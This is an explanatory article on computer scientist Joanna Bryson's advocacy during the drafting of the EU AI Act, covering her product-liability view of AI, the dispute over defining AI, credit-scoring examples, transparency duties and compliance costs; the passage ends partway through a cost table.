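# Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School on the EU AI Act

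## Joanna Bryson, the Hertie School and the making of the AI Act

Joanna Bryson is an American-born computer scientist and Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School, a private university of governance in Berlin. Since 2019 she has advised on, criticised and mostly defended the European Union's rules for artificial intelligence, which became the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act sets duties for those who build AI systems and those who use them in their work, with stricter duties for systems that could do more harm. Bryson reasons that AI is software, that software is a product, and that whoever makes and sells a product should answer for it. She therefore wants a law that covers many systems, costs little to comply with and rests on product law, which makes manufacturers responsible for the safety of what they sell and for the harm that defects cause.

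The fullest account of Bryson's part in the law is her chapter *From Definition to Regulation* in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025). It grew out of a conference talk and is chatty and candid, but some of its dates are wrong.

### From robots to regulation

Bryson built software before she wrote about law. In the Carnegie Council interview *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), she describes a degree in behavioural science at Chicago, five years as a professional programmer in the 1980s, doing everything from fixing printers to designing systems, and then a master's in AI at Edinburgh. She finished a PhD at MIT in 2001 on the systems engineering of real-time AI and taught computer science at the University of Bath from 2002 to 2019. Her engineering background shows in her policy work, where she has repeatedly told lawyers that people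 choose the data, the algorithm, the parameters and the tests, and that a company can record each choice.

Bryson entered policy through a British meeting on robot ethics in 2010, which two public research funders organised. It produced five Principles of Robotics. The World Economic Forum's profile page, *Joanna Bryson*, names her as a key author and describes the principles as the first national-level "soft" policy on AI ethics anywhere, meaning guidance without legal force. Three of them turned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots into duties of the robot's maker, owner or operator. The fourth, quoted in *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (Bryson, 2024), was that robots should not have deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and that their "machine nature should be transparent". The fifth was that a specific person should be answerable for each robot. The principles already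 contained much of what Bryson later asked of the EU, including that the duties fall on people and that nobody may pass off a machine as a person.

She also joined Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an ethics panel that the company soon cancelled. Google, she writes, has never paid her.

Bryson moved to Berlin in February 2020 (Hertie School, 2020), and Max Planck Law's *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty* still listed her as a full professor at the Hertie School in September 2026. She works at the school's Centre for Digital Governance, founded in 2019. The Hertie School describes the Centre's mission as promoting digitalisation "where appropriate" to improve public well-being. The Centre's research covers regulation, relations between government and business, and how digitalisation changes public administration. According to the school, the Centre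 also works to make AI systems transparent and accountable and studies which ethical standards help in judging a policy. Social media is another large topic, and Daniela Stockmann, the Centre's director since 2023, studies how Europe and China govern it (Hertie School, 2023).

Scholars at the Hertie School do not all agree about the AI Act. Bryson counts her colleague Lynn Kaack among the well-meaning people whose demands, in Kaack's case for sustainability, threatened to make the law too expensive.

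### The Act in outline

Three institutions make a law like the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes it. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, each adopt a position. Negotiators from all three then agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both approve it. The dates below come from the Council's *Timeline* and Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, except for the exact days of Parliament's two votes, which come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024).

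| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach agreement in trilogue |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament passes the Act, 523 votes to 46 |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves it |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |

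The Act's duties take effect in stages after its entry into force. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, since 2 August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, which are the core of the Act, do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI inside a product that already has its own safety rules, such as a lift or a toy. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to an amendment that delays them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside such products.

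"High-risk" is one of four risk levels set out in the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). The Act bans a few uses, such as "social scoring", the rating of people by their behaviour. It allows high-risk uses, such as medical software and recruitment tools, under strict conditions that include risk management, good data and human oversight. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or with certain AI-generated content. All other systems, like spam filters and video games, face no new obligations. Irina Orssich, a Commission official who worked on the law, puts the "vast majority" of AI systems in this last group. General-purpose models have separate rules, divided into two tiers.

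Most duties under the Act fall on the provider and the deployer. With a hiring tool, the provider is the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the employer that uses it to screen applicants. An applicant who answers the tool's questions is an end user, someone who interacts with the system but had no part in designing or deploying it. The 2021 draft called the deployer the "user", which made it easy to confuse the deployer with the applicant, and Bryson was among those who asked for the roles to be distinguished more clearly.

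### Bryson's routes into the negotiations

Bryson worked on the AI Act from outside the trilogues. She accepted invitations, answered consultations and posted her answers on her blog so that others could reuse them. Most of the evidence that this had any effect comes from her own chapter, written after the law had passed.

Bryson recalls that in December 2018, at a technology conference under Austria's presidency of the Council, she ran into Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who chaired the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the Commission. A member of the panel was berating him for having too few people on it who knew how AI is built, and he asked Bryson for a two-page bullet list. She posted it the next month as *A smart bureaucrat's guide to AI regulation*. In it, Bryson (2019) argues that AI is an artefact for which people must stay responsible, and that companies should keep secure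 records of how they develop and run it. She also writes that two "smart bureaucrats", whom she does not name, had asked for a "one pager", so this record from the time confirms that somebody asked for the list, but not who.

Bryson adds that much of the list influenced the group's final document, which is harder to check. Hughes-Jennett reports in *New Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, after an open consultation that drew more than 500 comments. Bryson also sent in comments. With that many contributors, an overlap between her list and the guidelines would not show where an idea came from. Bryson herself says she was "just amplifying and filtering" what she heard at events and read on Twitter.

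The second consultation concerned the Commission's white paper on AI, a policy document published on 19 February 2020 (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020, *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*). In *Regulating AI as a pervasive technology*, the response she filed that June, Bryson (2020) praised the paper warmly but asked for two large changes. She wanted the EU to regulate all software, with or without AI in it. She also objected to sorting systems into risk categories, since risk is a continuum and can shift quickly. She wanted companies instead to be strictly liable for the damage they cause, but able to limit that liability by proving due diligence, that is, by showing that they had followed known good practice and avoided known bad practice. The Act made neither change, since it covers only AI systems and kept the risk levels. Her request that new rules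 build on existing law for manufactured products was more successful, though the white paper had already discussed product safety and liability at length.

Bryson's strongest claim is that she influenced the Act through the German government. Michael Schönstein, a Hertie graduate who worked on AI policy at the federal labour ministry, took her to lunch within a week or two of her arrival in Berlin. She writes that he then carried her documents into the negotiations and that "Germany basically backed my recommendations". There is some independent evidence of her standing. The Hertie School reported that in 2020 Germany nominated her as one of its nine experts for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. She chaired a governance committee there for two years from 2021, according to SCAI's speaker biography, *Joanna J. Bryson*. The nomination shows that officials valued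 her advice, but confirming that Germany argued her case in Brussels would require the German negotiating papers or Schönstein's own account.

This channel closed after the federal election of September 2021 (Bryson's chapter dates it to 2020), when the Free Democrats, a small pro-market party, took over digital policy in the new coalition. Bryson describes a 90-minute telephone call with the official in charge, who insisted that machine learning differs from ordinary computing. She thought this was true but irrelevant, because a person refused a loan by a system needs an explanation whatever technology the system uses. Still angry, she wrote to an editor at *Wired*, which led to her 2022 essay, "Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI", arguing for a broad definition. Bryson says that people from the Parliament, the Commission and several parties thanked her for it. This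 suggests that the essay reached the readers she wanted, though it is weak evidence that it changed any votes.

By then she had a co-author, Meeri Haataja, whom she met at an online academic event during the pandemic. Together they wrote a paper on the Act's costs (August 2021), an article on the Commission's draft (March 2022) and another on Parliament's version (2023). The chapter introduces Haataja as someone who has run and consulted for software companies. More specifically, she heads Saidot, a Finnish company that sells AI governance software, and such a company gains customers when a law obliges firms to document and monitor their AI. This is no reason to dismiss the articles, and estimating compliance costs requires experience of compliance work, but reassurance about those costs came partly from someone with a commercial interest in the law's passing.

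In their March 2022 article, Bryson and Haataja praised most of the draft and asked for changes, mainly to the rules on roles, data and documentation. Bryson reports that almost all of these changes appeared in later drafts, with the fixed risk levels as the one exception. She calls this "incredible". It may only mean that many critics saw the same weaknesses. Bryson and Haataja themselves thought the weaknesses were evident, and wrote more praise than criticism because they feared that others would use them to defeat the whole project.

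Bryson's last intervention came in November 2023, when the trilogue was close to failing. In *The Last Push*, she addressed a page of bullet points to "sleep-deprived" negotiators. She urged them to finish now, because a delay would give companies more time to lobby and could push the matter past the 2024 elections to a new Parliament. She asked them to keep the law cheap and general, and to remove the environmental and social impact assessments, which in her view belonged in separate laws because they were not specific to AI. She wanted cameras in public places to be used only to find specific people, such as abducted children and terrorism suspects, and never to track everyone. She also advised the negotiators not to worry about general-purpose models. They reached agreement on 9 December, but the text only partly matched her advice. It included special rules for general-purpose models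 and, by her reckoning, kept some of the costly assessments.

### Why the EU should regulate at all

Bryson gave the AI Act a lot of her time, but she ranks it low. She calls it "beautifully boring" because it mainly confirms that product law applies to software. The harms that first worried her came from the power of companies such as Google and Twitter, and she thinks three other EU laws deal with those harms better.

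The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018. It requires a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data, and it gives people a right to have an entirely automated decision reviewed. Bryson compares personal data to airspace, which no country needed to defend until there were aeroplanes. In her view, data needs defending now because AI has made information about people so much easier to search and exploit. The Digital Services Act covers the profiling of users, targeted advertising and the recommender systems that pick what people see online. Companies must assess the risks of their own services, and the authorities check those assessments. Bryson traces the need for the act to the Brexit and Trump votes of 2016, when different voters saw different online advertisements and nobody kept a public record of them, which election law required, at least in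 Britain. The Digital Markets Act addresses the dominance of the largest platforms. Bryson sees the back and forth between regulator and company as new, with penalties that can change as the company responds. She had doubted that the EU needed the act and would have preferred the courts to give more support to its existing competition authority.

Compared with these, Bryson writes, the AI Act has sometimes looked to her like a "decoy" that kept American companies busy while the laws that mattered went through. She mentions this in passing and gives no evidence that anyone in Brussels planned it. The timing also fits poorly, since both of the other Acts became law in 2022 and the fiercest lobbying she describes, over generative AI, came in 2023. Her view that the other two Acts matter more is more convincing than the decoy theory, because a law on the safety of individual systems does little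 about a company's size or its hold over public debate.

Bryson disputes the complaint that all this regulation holds Europe back. She says the data protection law was meant to help business by replacing the separate rules of 28 countries with one set. She believes the gain exceeded the cost of compliance even for small firms, based on a student's work that had not been peer reviewed when she cited it. She also concedes that weak enforcement of the law has been a big problem, which makes its effects harder to judge.

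Her other piece of evidence is a 2021 paper with Helena Malikova, "Is There an AI Cold War?". Commentators usually judged a region's strength in AI by its few most valuable companies, which favours countries that let companies grow very large. Bryson and Malikova instead included every company that was defending at least two patents in 2019 in a World Intellectual Property Organization category that covers a good deal of AI. They then added up the patents and the companies' market value for each region. On both measures, the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) was comparable to China. The total for countries outside Europe, China and the United States exceeded that of Europe and China combined, and the United States exceeded all the others put together.

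Bryson concludes from this that the EU is "doing a great job of innovation". The data don't support that, at least as a defence of regulation. They cover only 2019, one year after the data protection law took effect and five before the AI Act did, and patents in force in 2019 often reflect research from well before either. The paper doesn't compare Europe before and after a law, or similar firms inside and outside its reach. Read naively, the figures would even favour opponents of regulation, since the country with the lightest rules came first by a wide margin. Market value is also a rough measure, because a carmaker with two AI patents counts at its full value, and American share prices are high for reasons that have little to do with AI, as Bryson partly acknowledges. She herself calls the choice of patent category "somewhat arbitrary". The paper does rebut the claim that Europe has no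 AI expertise and so no business regulating it, but a count of patents in one year can't show whether Europe would have more expertise without its rules.

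## Defining AI broadly and regulating it as a product

Bryson's argument for treating AI as a product starts with the meanings of "artificial" and "intelligence". In her chapter in Raue and colleagues, she borrows a definition of intelligence from George Romanes's 1882 work on animal minds, where it is an animal's capacity to adjust its behaviour to changing conditions. More generally, intelligence is computing an action from context. A dog does this when it moves out of the sun, and a thermostat does it in a very small way. Computing takes time, space and energy, so complete knowledge is impossible and AI always has some environmental impact. Something is "artificial" if somebody made it on purpose.

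Bryson holds that anyone who makes something on purpose is responsible for it. She also argues on practical grounds that responsibility should stay with people, because the law can only influence those who understand its penalties and want to avoid them. In the case of manufactured products, those are human adults. An AI system is therefore never responsible for what it does, not even jointly with the person using it.

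The practical reason is a stronger argument than the definition. Even if a court knows that people made a system on purpose, it still has to decide which of them should pay for the harm it does, and how much of the blame belongs to a customer who misused it. A legislature could also still decide that the machine itself should pay.

### Legal personhood for machines

In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Bryson argued against this the same year in *Of, for, and by the people*, an article she wrote with the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant.

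The three accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person. A legal person is anything to which the law gives rights and duties, and companies and a river in New Zealand already have that status. They worry about what would happen to people with a claim against a robot, and above all that companies would use robots to shield themselves from liability. They point to the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the world market for tin. The Council ran up debts that it couldn't pay after the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors tried to recover the money from those states but failed because their contracts were with the Council alone.

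Bryson, Diamantis and Grant object to requiring makers to give each robot a fund, because the money could easily be taken out and a court has no good way to punish a robot whose fund is empty. Compulsory insurance would be harder to dismiss, because the insurer would pay however little money the robot had. But somebody, presumably the maker or the owner, would have to buy the policy, and the law might as well make that person liable from the start.

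### Product law applied to software

Product law makes a person or company liable from the start. It also requires due diligence, which Bryson argues keeps the rules up to date because the industry itself establishes good practice. For example, if one maker of hiring software publishes an inexpensive test for whether a tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, its competitors can no longer say that nobody knows how to check. A competitor that skips the test will struggle to claim due diligence, so the standard rises without a parliament having to amend the law.

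This depends on companies publishing what they learn, but a company that finds a cheap way to avoid lawsuits may prefer to keep it secret. Companies can also raise a standard for bad reasons. Haataja and Bryson (2022) warn in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* that an industry can capture standards and use them to keep new competitors out.

People often told Bryson that software could not be regulated as a product because it was a service and relied on libraries, collections of ready-made code, that kept changing. She compares this to a builder who denies responsibility for a collapsed bridge because the concrete was bad. Just as builders have to check their concrete, software companies have to check their libraries and "lock down" the versions they use, so that nothing changes unnoticed. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, the company must also guarantee that it will continue to perform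 as promised.

The bridge comparison works better as an answer to the complaint about libraries than to the complaint about services. Concrete stays as it is once it has set, but a company can change its software every week, on its own computers, without the customer ever holding a copy. Bryson replies that a company can use AI to perform a service, and developing AI can be a service too, but the AI itself is a product. The comparison doesn't prove that software should be classified this way, but doing so is sensible because a faulty diagnosis program does the same harm whether a hospital installs it or reaches it over the internet.

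### Who answers along the supply chain

Another company often comes between an AI system's developer and the people the system affects. Haataja and Bryson cite a Commission survey in which 60 per cent of organisations reported buying AI ready to use. They therefore support the Act's division of duties between provider and deployer, and they would give no duties to end users, who usually lack the inside information and technical skill needed to judge whether a complex product is trustworthy.

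The 2021 draft relied on monitoring. Providers had to collect data on how their high-risk systems performed after the sale, and deployers had to watch for risks and report them. The draft gave individuals no way to complain about harm, which Haataja and Bryson thought logical because an end user couldn't evaluate whether a system met the requirements. This reasoning goes too far, because an applicant who can't test a hiring tool can still report that it rejected her within a second, and such reports help an authority decide where to look. Haataja and Bryson partly concede this by recommending feedback channels for end users, and the final Act includes a right to complain to a national authority. They also counted on a separate civil liability regime that the Commission was planning.

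### The dispute over the definition

These duties apply only to systems that count as AI, so companies had good reason to fight over the definition. Under the 2021 draft, AI was software that generated outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for human-defined objectives. It also had to be built with machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, or statistical methods, which were listed in an annex. Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?* (2021) began as an attempt to improve this wording and ended by suggesting there might be a better approach than regulating something so poorly specified.

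Haataja and Bryson wanted to define AI by its applications. They asked that the annex be only a set of examples and that the law cover any automated system that produced similar outcomes. They argued that a closed list would give companies a motive to choose an obscure technique over an established and transparent one.

Others wanted the Act to cover only "complex" machine learning and reasoning "ordinarily understood" to be intelligent. Bryson (2022) criticized this approach in her *Wired* essay of 2 March. According to the Hertie School, she warned that the narrower definition could leave AI without enough oversight, and argued that a simple, broad one would encourage clear, maintainable systems. She later summarized the essay as arguing that what matters is the impact a system might have, regardless of how it works.

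Her quarrel with the German official was about the same point. She writes that she doesn't care whether a lender's system runs on "clockwork and hamsters". She had a similar exchange with a Google employee, who claimed on a panel that only machine-learning algorithms less than 12 months old were high-risk. Bryson replied that people had been "liking kittens" online for at least four years before Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, made such data dangerous.

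Part of this argument works against Bryson. A law limited to complex machine learning would encourage developers to choose the simple, transparent techniques she favors, because they would avoid the costs of complying. A closed list like the one in the 2021 draft is what would encourage them to choose obscure techniques. Her point about impact is a better objection to the narrow definition, because simple systems can do a lot of harm.

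O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, describes such a case. When the pandemic cancelled British school exams in 2020, regulators used decades-old statistical methods to derive grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. Students and parents protested, and senior officials resigned. But O'Shaughnessy also describes a drawback of broad definitions. In 2017, New York's city council created a task force on the city's use of automated decision systems. A city agency objected that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas, and by the end of its eighteen months the task force was only trying to define what the city should oversee. A narrower law is easier to enforce and obey because companies can tell whether it applies to them. O'Shaughnessy still recommends starting with a broad definition and narrowing it only where enforcement requires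 it or where a harm is unique to complex systems.

Lenders made a more specific case for narrowing the definition. In the European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2024), seven industry associations argue that most credit scores come from simple statistical methods that people can follow and audit, and that supervisors have overseen for decades. They wanted the Act to cover these methods only when combined with machine learning. Their point about supervision is good, because a second set of checks on the same model costs money and may protect nobody. They are less convincing when they call the methods "rule-based". One of the methods, logistic regression, takes its weights from data on past loans and can pick up past discrimination from that data.

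### One refused loan under four sets of rules

Suppose that a software company sells a bank a tool for estimating the risk that an applicant won't repay. It uses *d*, the share of income that already goes on debts, and *m*, the number of payments missed in the past year. The numbers below are only an illustration:

z = −3 + 4*d* + 0.8*m*

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who spends half her income on debts and has missed one payment has a z of −0.2, which makes her risk 45 per cent. The bank refuses anyone above 30 per cent.

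The calculation fits into one spreadsheet cell. A credit officer may have picked the weights −3, 4 and 0.8 from experience, or a program may have fitted them to thousands of past loans, which would make the formula a logistic regression. The company could also replace the formula with a neural network, a far more complex model trained on the same loans. The applicant might get the same refusal from all three.

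| Tool | 2021 draft | Complex machine learning only | Final Act with 2025 guidelines | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with an officer's weights | Arguable | Outside | Outside | A product, but no compensation for lost money |
| Formula with fitted weights | Covered | Outside | Disputed | Same |
| Neural network | Covered | Covered | Covered | Same |

The final Act has no annex of techniques. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and the officer's formula is such a system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) likewise exclude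 standard spreadsheets without AI features.

The formula with fitted weights is harder to classify. The Commission's guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission reasons that these systems infer but remain "basic data processing", and that many years of use can be a sign of this. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the exclusion applies to regression only when it aids optimisation. On that reading, a regression that helps make decisions about people would count as AI.

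ICCL has the better argument on the wording. Under Recital 12, a system that learns goes beyond basic data processing, and fitting weights to past loans is learning from data. How long banks have used the method is irrelevant. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association and a signatory of the lenders' statement, says it helped move the Commission towards a narrower interpretation. The passages that ICCL criticised in February 2025 were still in the text the Commission adopted in July.

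The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* explains that the Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a scoring tool that counts as AI will have to meet the Act's main duties. But Data Protection Report's *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025) points out that excluding regression could free many credit-scoring systems from those duties.

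Bryson therefore got only part of what she wanted. The Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their use, but a system must first meet the Act's definition of AI, which depends on how it works. Two applicants could be refused by the same formula, and only one of them might have the Act's protection. The other could still ask for a review under the General Data Protection Regulation if the decision was entirely automated.

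### Which law made software a product

In January 2024, Bryson wrote that the AI Act "finally clarifies that digital products are products". This is an overstatement, because the Act covers only AI and doesn't settle the question for most other software. For the systems it does cover, the Act gives companies safety duties like those of other manufacturers, but it doesn't give injured people a claim to compensation.

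The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, does provide such a claim. Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI* describes it as the first to bring software under no-fault liability, whether the software stands alone, sits inside a device or forms part of a service. In 2022, Bryson and Haataja had asked for the AI Act to state explicitly that all software is a product. In her 2025 chapter, Bryson credits the directive with doing this.

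The directive is also stricter than Bryson's account of due diligence suggests. She writes that the maker of a simple system should easily be able to defend itself against a charge of negligence. But manufacturers are liable under the directive regardless of fault, as Inside Privacy explains, so the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. A company that followed every good practice may still have to pay if its product was defective and caused harm, though good records would help it show that the product wasn't defective.

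The directive also addresses the difference between software and concrete. Januschewsky writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, as long as it controls the software.

None of this helps the refused applicant much. The directive covers harm to people but not lost money, as ActuIA notes in *Agents IA* (2026). It also covers damage to property and, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), lost data. An applicant who has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate has suffered none of the harms it covers, whichever tool the bank used. The same is true of many people whom a hiring or admissions system wrongly rejects, so product liability does little about some of the harms that the Act's high-risk list is meant to address.

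The directive applies to products that companies sell or put into service from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive needs national laws to put it into effect, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* gives 9 December as the deadline for those too. Januschewsky reported that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

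### The missing liability law

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the liability regime that Haataja and Bryson had counted on as two directives, a revised Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove a claim under national law against a company whose fault had caused harm through AI. It could have helped the refused applicant in countries where national law compensates people for financial loss.

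The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and has since done so. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, talks with Jahangir (2026) about the gaps this left and argues for new legislation. One difficulty is assigning responsibility when several companies have contributed to a system. Recent incidents with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have made this more urgent.

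In October 2026, members of the Parliament were split over whether to bring the rules back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Bryson would agree, but product liability already covers exploding chargers. The refused applicant can bring only the claims her own country's law allows, and will usually have to prove that the company was at fault.

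## Transparency, documentation and cost in the rules for high-risk systems

An applicant who has to prove that a bank or its software supplier was at fault needs evidence, and most of it is in those companies' files. The AI Act's documentation duties make sure that these files exist. Haataja and Bryson strongly supported these duties in their 2022 article. They argued that once the rules were in place, companies could no longer claim that documenting AI was impossible, and ignorance of good practice would count as negligence.

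### Records, instructions and a public database

The provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation covering the system's purpose, main design choices, data, tests for accuracy and bias, known risks and any later changes. Haataja and Bryson want this documentation to be based on the system's own code, data and development history. Programmers already use revision control, which records who changed which line and when. If a bank's scoring tool rejected an applicant on 3 March, the revision history would show which weights the tool used that day. A report written only for the regulator could describe weights the tool never used. Haataja and Bryson use "Volkswagen" as a verb for this, after the carmaker whose software reduced a car's exhaust emissions only during tests.

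A code history is limited as evidence because it shows what changed but often not why. For a neural network with millions of weights, it identifies the version that refused the applicant but doesn't explain the refusal. The test results in the file matter more for such networks because they can show whether the tool makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

The provider must also give the deployer instructions for use, which state the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and need for human oversight. A bank could learn from them that a tool performs badly on people with short credit histories. Haataja and Bryson expected these instructions to be included in contracts quickly. They also wanted the words "when appropriate" removed from the draft so that the instructions would always describe the input data. Article 13 of the final Act still contains those words.

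Haataja and Bryson were most enthusiastic about a public EU database of stand-alone high-risk systems, which they called a "golden secret" of the proposal. Journalists and researchers could use it to connect an incident at one company with similar systems elsewhere, and it would cost providers little because they would already have the documents. Haataja and Bryson wanted to open it to voluntary registration of all AI systems. The final Act kept the database for high-risk systems but put those for policing, migration and border control in a section closed to the public. Public authorities must register that they use a system, but most private deployers need not, so a loan applicant will be able to look up a credit-scoring tool but may not be able to find out whether her bank uses it.

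### Telling people that they face an AI

Haataja and Bryson also praised the draft's notice rule, which they summarised as making end users aware that they are interacting with an AI system. They liked that users would see the notice at the moment of use, unlike the privacy policies that companies publish under data protection law. The rule could be read as requiring all AI to be identified as such, which would fit the principle Bryson helped to write in 2010 that a robot's machine nature should be transparent.

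Article 50 is much narrower, and most AI needs no label. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by physical traits. Exceptions include some police uses and AI-written text that a human editor has reviewed.

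EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the authorities began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

A scoring tool that never interacts with the applicant falls outside Article 50. Article 26 covers it instead, by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

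### The eight recommendations

Haataja and Bryson's 2022 article made eight recommendations for changing the draft.

| Recommendation | Parliament's draft, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| State that all software is a product | No | No, though the revised Product Liability Directive does |
| Define AI by its uses | List of techniques removed | List removed, but the definition still depends on how a system works |
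| Align the Act with data protection law | Largely | Largely |
| Fine public bodies that break the rules | Each country sets its own rules | Each country decides how far to fine them |
| Settle which uses to ban | Full ban on live face recognition in public | Ban, with exceptions for the police |
| Replace "bias-free" data with a realistic duty | Yes | Yes |
| Clarify how duties grow with a start-up's impact | More help for small firms, but no such rule | Simpler documents and lower maximum fines, but no such rule |
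| Give affected people a say | Deployers must consult them | An advisory forum, but no duty to consult |

Judging by this table, Bryson's claim in Raue and colleagues that later drafts made almost all of the changes looks overstated. Parliament met about five of the eight recommendations, some only in part, and did little or nothing about the status of software, public-sector fines and growing start-ups. In 2023 Haataja and Bryson again asked for a broad definition and for product law to cover all software. Bryson's claim is better supported for a smaller request, that the law call organisations using AI "deployers" instead of "users".

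The recommendation on public bodies was not adopted, and Article 99 still lets each country decide whether its authorities can be fined. Haataja and Bryson called it "simply unacceptable" that a country could exempt them, since authorities run many of the banned and high-risk uses. Private suppliers would risk penalties while their public customers had less reason to supervise the systems properly. An agency will notice losing part of its budget, even if the fine partly moves public money from one budget to another.

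Bryson suspected that a company had planted a requirement for "bias-free" data to make the Act impossible to enforce. She points out that data with no bias at all would be noise, and that developers need data that represents people properly, such as medical data on women as well as men. Her objection is sound, but the 2021 draft required data to be "free of errors and complete" and examined for possible biases, not free of bias. No large dataset could be entirely complete and free of errors either, and the final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

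### Faces in public places

In 2022, Haataja and Bryson complained that the Commission had banned live face recognition by police in public places but allowed so many exceptions that surveillance could continue as usual. Kidnappings, one of the exceptions, happen every day, mostly in custody disputes. They asked the Commission either to ban the practice or to regulate it carefully. In her November 2023 advice to the negotiators, Bryson chose regulation, with searches allowed only for specific people.

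The final Act comes close to this. Police may use live recognition to search for specific victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes such as murder. National law must permit this use, and a court or an independent authority must approve it, though in urgent cases the approval can come afterwards. García Majado, a legal scholar who also writes in Raue and colleagues, traces how the list of bans grew during the negotiations. For example, Parliament secured new bans on certain face databases and some emotion recognition. García Majado finds the bans vague and full of exceptions.

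Bryson compares the permitted searches to a passport gate. The comparison makes them seem less intrusive than they are, because a gate checks one face against one photograph, whereas a camera looking for an abducted child has to check every passer-by. Suppose that a city's cameras scan 100,000 people a day and wrongly match one in a thousand. The police would get 100 false alarms a day, even if the system immediately deleted all the other faces.

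Bryson worries that a later government, or a hacker, could take over a lawful camera network and track everyone. She suggests building in a way to destroy such a system in an emergency, and concedes that if this isn't technically possible, limiting the technology may make sense. This risk is a good argument for Parliament's full ban, which Haataja and Bryson had called "understandable" in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation* (2023).

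### Proportionality

Proportionality is the principle that a duty should be no heavier than the risk warrants. The Act applies it mainly through its risk levels, and the Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk. Haataja and Bryson liked the levels but wanted finer steps. Under their proposal, the levels would set a minimum, and a company that saw more risk in its product could voluntarily take on some duties from the next level up. If the product later caused harm, this extra work would count in the company's favour. They also wanted duties to take account of scale, since a start-up's tool can go from affecting four people to 40 million without a change in purpose.

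Bryson admits that companies seem to prefer the fixed levels, which the Act kept, because they want to know their obligations in advance. This is reasonable, particularly for a small firm that can't afford a lawyer to estimate how much diligence a court would expect.

### What a €170,000 project would pay

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Most providers of stand-alone systems can do this themselves. Haataja and Bryson found most of the Commission's cost estimates for a typical €170,000 AI project reasonable, but warned that costs could become disproportionate if many more systems needed an outside assessment. The table adds the cost of a quality management system, the internal procedures that every high-risk provider must have. This cost comes from *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI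 Act* (2021) by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the cost study behind the Commission's estimates.

| Cost | Who pays | Amount | Share of €170,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | Provider | €6,000–7,000 | about 4% |
| Outside assessment, if needed | Provider | €3,000–7,500 | 2–4% |
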